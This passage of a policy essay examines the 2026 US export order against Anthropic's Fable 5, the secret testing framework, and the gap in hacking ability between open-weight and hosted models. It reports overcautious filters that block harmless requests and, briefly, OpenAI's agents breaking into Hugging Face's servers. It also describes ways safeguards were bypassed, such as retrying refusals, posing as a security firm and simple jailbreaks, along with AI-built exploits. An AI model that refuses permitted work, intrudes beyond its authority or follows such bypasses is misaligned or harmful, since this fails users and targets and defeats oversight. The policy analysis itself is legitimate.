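On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6. It had planned to open the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the list wasn't public and that nobody could apply to join it. Sam Altman called the limit "bad news" when he announced it, and OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

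OpenAI had received no export letter, and as far as the public knows it broke no rule by planning a full launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues, very likely correctly, that the company was reacting to what had happened to Anthropic. When a congressman asked Kessler how he could make the next developer volunteer, Kessler all but confirmed this by answering that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

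People on the right have said much the same as the Center for American Progress, a liberal group with many other complaints about Trump. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement an involuntary licensing regime and objected above all that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass.

The framework that Trump had ordered was due on 1 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials met the deadline but wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. By September the large developers had read the framework, but most developers of open-source models had been left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A company that knows the test can design its next model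 to pass, while its smaller competitors have to guess or build a model that is safely below any likely threshold.

The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the freedom-of-information law. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in early November the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents, despite its September agreement with the group. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders still didn't know in October: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating companies may still show their models to foreign governments.

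That last uncertainty matters abroad because Britain and other allies want to test new models too, and their hospitals and banks run the same software as American ones. Allies had already lost Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks without warning. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the American approach as volatile and as undercutting global safety at a pivotal time.

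It is also unclear whether the testers can work independently. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which matches the term Trump urged on the United Nations. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported, citing anonymous sources, that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House may have good reasons to want quick news of a dangerous model. But the centre's findings would be the natural check on a White House decision about who may release which models, and they are a weaker check if the White House also supervises the people who write them.

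Officials thus gained influence over who gets early access to any model that the NSA's director puts in the covered class. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines one political party getting a powerful new model before an election while the other is refused. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but it would be hard to find out because the list is secret and there is no right to apply.

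### What the weapon label gained

Trump's officials have a better case than most critics allow. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model behind a set of filters. On the afternoon of 12 June, officials had a report from a company both sides trusted that somebody had got past one of those filters, and they could not find out by evening how many other ways through existed. If attackers had found a serious one, they could have obtained working attacks over the weekend, and no later order could have recovered them. A pause costs money, but the government can lift it, as it did after eighteen days.

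No safety statute let an agency pull a dangerous model from sale, so if Anthropic really had refused to act, officials could either use export law or keep asking. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block a model when an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks.

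This argument strongly supports having an emergency power and using it, but gives much weaker support for treating the model as an export. The danger that worried Amazon's researchers doesn't depend on the user's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the letter would have let an American ransomware gang keep Fable 5 while a hospital in Hamburg lost it. The order protected Americans from American criminals only because the company couldn't block only foreign users and had to shut everyone out.

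The settlement terms also had little to do with foreigners. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and none of the three promises Lutnick listed concerns nationality or Chinese intelligence. A regulator dealing with a faulty car would similarly ask for a repair, reports of further faults, and advance notice of the next model. Whatever the letter called Fable, the officials who negotiated the settlement seem to have treated it as a defective product.

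The Atlantic Council outlines a possible safety rule. Officials would publish the criteria for restricting a model and document their finding of broad, continuing harm. They would send that finding to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. The rule would still have allowed a shutdown of Fable 5 on the Friday, but the relevant committees would have seen the evidence by Sunday evening, and the order would have expired on 12 July unless renewed. Anthropic could have appealed with its own test results instead of negotiating in private, and the next developer would have known what could lead to a restriction.

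A rule like that might be slower. Officials would need someone who could write a convincing finding in an afternoon, and if the rule required too much evidence, they might wait for proof while attackers worked. Publishing exact thresholds could also reveal to hostile states which abilities the NSA worries about, although a government can publish the kind of harm and keep the test questions secret.

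However, the export letter gave the government some leverage. Anthropic promised it earlier access to models, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. Most of these promises built on nearly two years of joint work, so friendlier pressure might have achieved much of the same. The letter probably had a larger effect on other developers, who now have a reason to submit models for testing that they didn't have on 11 June. A defender could fairly say that Lutnick got the country a testing regime in three weeks while Congress was still drafting bills. But this leverage lasts only while companies believe that Commerce could win in court or hurt them badly before losing.

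Most users lost access to the models for nineteen days, though a few American organisations were exempted from 26 June. The defenders using Mythos 5 lost it for two weeks, even though Anthropic had already chosen them for their work and the reported bypass concerned Fable's filters. Ordinary programmers are still slightly affected, because the new filter blocks more harmless requests than the old one. If Anthropic's tests are right, the benefit was a filter that blocks something several other models would do anyway.

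Export control has an advantage over a safety recall when a developer sends model weights abroad, because it can stop the transfer before it happens. A recall can switch off a hosted model, but not a copy running on someone else's computers. The 2025 rule on closed weights targeted such transfers. The Commerce Department dropped it, citing innovation, a year before trying to require licenses for people's questions to Fable.

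## How well do the older cases fit AI?

Critics of the June 2026 order often compared it with the encryption controls of the 1990s and expected it to fail for the same reasons. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) also compared the order with the 2013 spyware rules and wrote that software "does not behave like a centrifuge or a ballistic missile".

His history is slightly oversimplified, because the encryption controls had some effect for years before foreigners and volunteers undermined them. Whether AI controls will be undermined too depends on who holds copies, who else can supply the product, and what attackers and defenders do with it. These factors differ so much between hosted and open-weight models that "AI" is often too broad a category to compare with the older cases.

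### Copies

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide, its users had no copies to fall back on. Nobody could have done the same to PGP, the Liberator files or Blaze's paper on master keys, because people had their own copies.

Open-weight models are much more like PGP. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who publish weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, control access, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Safeguards that come with the weights don't help much. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

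Model weights are harder to use than a gun file or a lock manual, though. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would fill 320 gigabytes, and running them takes hardware that few people have at home. Anyone can rent that hardware, so the requirement hinders a bored teenager but hardly affects a criminal gang.

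Rivals can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by distillation. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An average of about 670 exchanges per account might not look odd for a busy programmer. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused one of the three, Moonshot, of building its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Fable.

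If Kratsios is right, switching a model off doesn't undo what rivals have already learned from it. They still need chips to train the copy, and officials could in principle track those chips. But he also said that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand.

### How far behind are the free models?

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models trail hosted ones is to take an open-weight model's test score and find the first day a hosted model reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for 3 December. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. In May, Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, had put the average gap since January at four months.

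The gap in hacking ability is wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skill. GLM-5.3 scored 160 in *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), just below two models from April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (162) and Anthropic's Mythos Preview (165). The best hosted models had reached 171 by October. AISI's summer tests showed a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

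These estimates could be off in either direction. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. The gap can also disappear on a single test. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at finding known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but it came third at building exploits.

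A half-year delay is useful if somebody uses it. A hospital that needs eleven weeks to get a flaw fixed could finish well within that time. The encryption controls provided less of a delay, because by 1999 foreign products were about as good as American ones.

### The model released the day after

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Lutnick's letter, and published its weights on 16 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this "the market's reply" and say the timing was no coincidence. Z.ai may well have chosen the date to embarrass Washington, but training a model takes much longer than a day, so GLM-5.2 would presumably have come out that summer anyway.

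GLM-5.2 was also a poor substitute for what Lutnick had restricted. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged it probably the best open-weight model for hacking but still well below the strongest American hosted models. AISI found it about as good as an Anthropic model from February at individual hacking tasks, and about as good as one from the previous November at long attacks. A programmer in Toronto who had lost Fable could probably make do with it, but it would not give a spy the hacking skills of Mythos 5.

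By August, GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had come close in capability to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release in April. American export law has little hold over GLM-5.3 because Z.ai is Chinese and, as Stout notes, the usual exemption for published software applies. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, even the voluntary American testing framework leaves out open models so far. Officials are therefore supervising models whose use providers can monitor, but not open models, whose use nobody can monitor.

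### Who uses Chinese models

In the encryption dispute, foreign products existed but most people never used them. Customers have adopted foreign AI much faster. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, measures traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of its nine busiest models were Chinese, and those six handled 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese. Chinese models also handled about 58% of American companies' OpenRouter tokens in July, up from under 10% in early 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*.

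Those shares exaggerate how much of the market China has. OpenRouter's figures leave out traffic to the developers' own services, cloud platforms and consumer apps. Counting tokens also favours cheap models that people use in bulk, and Yicai Global says American models still compete well for work that customers pay a lot for. Downloads are no better a guide. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but warns that a download isn't the same as a working product.

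Lutnick's order can't have started the shift, because Chinese models overtook American ones among those companies in March. Older controls may have contributed. Stout cites a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues, which found that a 2007 American rule on exports to China reduced imports of the targeted goods at first but also led the affected Chinese firms to do more research and file more patents in the same technologies.

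Foreign availability is a stronger objection to controls on AI for ordinary office work and programming than it was to encryption controls. The objection is weaker for the best hacking models, at least for the first few months.

### What attackers gain

The evidence on biology is more reassuring than the evidence on hacking. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

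This null result doesn't rule out a large benefit from AI. If 10% of unaided novices finished the work and 20% of those with AI did, a trial with about 76 people in each group would fail to detect the difference more often than not. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and a null result for novices doesn't settle how much a trained biologist might gain. Still, the trial suggests that being able to ask good questions doesn't give someone hands-on skill.

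Hacking has no such bottleneck. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it publishes the corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the correction can work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes for six recent Firefox releases. The model built a working attack for each release, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the victim's computer and steal saved passwords.

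AISI has also tested whole attacks on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did so more often. GLM-5.2 got about as far as an older Anthropic model, but a long run cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for the older model. These simulated networks have no staff defending them, so a real break-in would be harder.

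Real attackers have used AI too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Such hackers could presumably have attacked without AI, so it mostly saved them labour. In August, Axios reported that researchers at Dream, a security company, had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

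Experts may gain less skill than the test scores suggest. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without a model like Mythos. That is a fair reply to the claim that AI lets people do what nobody could do before, but it does less to address the worry raised by the Firefox result, that $1,000 can now buy what used to take a scarce expert. A trial like the biology one would help show how much a complete beginner could do with that money.

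### What defenders gain

Every test above also measures something that defenders want. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic. Finding a flaw also doesn't help anyone until someone repairs it, so the number of repairs would be more informative. But Glasswing's members couldn't have used Mythos Preview to find the flaws if the government had kept it from everyone.

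Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July. Z.ai argued that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software shouldn't have to depend on a few companies for advanced tools, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Stout similarly argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of ordinary devices.

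Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, told The Next Web that this optimism is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox experiment strengthens his point, because each flaw that Glasswing's defenders fix in public becomes a clue for anyone with GLM-5.3. Even a successful head start can therefore put organizations that are slow to install fixes at risk. Browser makers could shorten the wait between publishing a fix and shipping it, but a hospital that takes 40 days to install anything would still be exposed after the fix shipped.

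### What a hosted service can do about misuse

Because a provider runs the model on its own computers, it can treat customers differently and change its mind about them later. Sellers of exploits have some of this control over their buyers, but they lose it once they deliver the exploit.

The strictest measure is vetted access. Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before they can use the models that are best at building exploits, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme resembles Glasswing. Z.ai vetted access to GLM-5.3 only temporarily. It gave the model to selected security partners for two weeks of testing and then published the weights, after which anyone could use it without vetting. It has become less clear who does the vetting. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC story, cited anonymous sources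 who said that future programmes of this kind would need government approval for each partner. A White House official replied that companies decide for themselves.

Registration is probably a real obstacle for a criminal who would have to impersonate a hospital chain, with its contracts and staff. Checks on ordinary accounts look much weaker, judging by the 24,000 fraudulent ones, and banning one account is only a small setback for someone who has thousands more.

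Cody doubts that monitoring can work, because nothing in a request distinguishes defensive work from an attack. The hackers in the 2025 case got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorised tests. He is right about a single request, but a provider can also see the signs Stout lists, which are account creation, payment details, the use of proxies to hide a location, and patterns in the questions. A hospital's team might examine the same booking system for weeks, while a criminal might try the addresses of twenty different companies. Monitoring did uncover the 2025 campaign, but only after the hackers had gone after some 30 targets.

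Filters that refuse dangerous requests seem to work better on hosted models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques never worked on protected Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but AISI's experience with earlier open models supports the same conclusion. Hosted filters can also fail, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5.

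There is little public evidence about wrongly refused users beyond Anthropic's admission that Fable 5's new filter is stricter with harmless requests. When attackers are rare, most of the people a filter refuses can be innocent, even if the filter is very accurate. Suppose a service gets a million security questions a day, a thousand of them from attackers, and its filter blocks 99% of the attackers' questions and 2% of everyone else's. It would block 990 questions from attackers and nearly 20,000 from legitimate users. Some of those users would give up, and others would download an open model that doesn't refuse.

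### One model, many skills

No single older technology is a good guide to Fable 5, because it can write an exploit, a laboratory protocol or a wedding speech, whereas a lock pick does one job. Its hacking skill resembles the exploit trade, while its help with biology looks more like the chemical case, where having the recipe is only the first step. Wang and colleagues warned that a rule for the whole model will probably fit some of these skills badly.

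The table marks with "no older match" the points on which AI resembles none of the earlier technologies.

| | Can anyone take it back? | Equivalent from abroad | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | No | Yes, of similar quality, but few people used it | Secret messages | Protection for almost any data |
| Exploits | No, but a fix can make one useless | Yes, from foreign brokers | Entry to many devices from a distance | The maker learns what to fix |
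| Lock-picking knowledge | No | Yes | Entry to one door at a time, in person | Buyers can choose better locks |
| Gun files | No | Yes, including foreign designs | An untraceable gun, after some work | Little |
| Chemical weapons | Inspectors can find and destroy stockpiles | Limited, since nearly every country has joined the ban | Mass killing, but only with large amounts of material | Little from the weapon, much from the ordinary chemicals |
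| Open-weight AI | No | Yes, and widely used | Cheap working exploits; no clear gain for novices in the laboratory | Private, low-cost help with finding flaws |
| Hosted AI | No older match: the provider can switch it off everywhere within hours | No older match: free substitutes follow a few months later and keep improving | The strongest help, but no older match: the provider can watch each use and refuse | The strongest help, for those the provider accepts |
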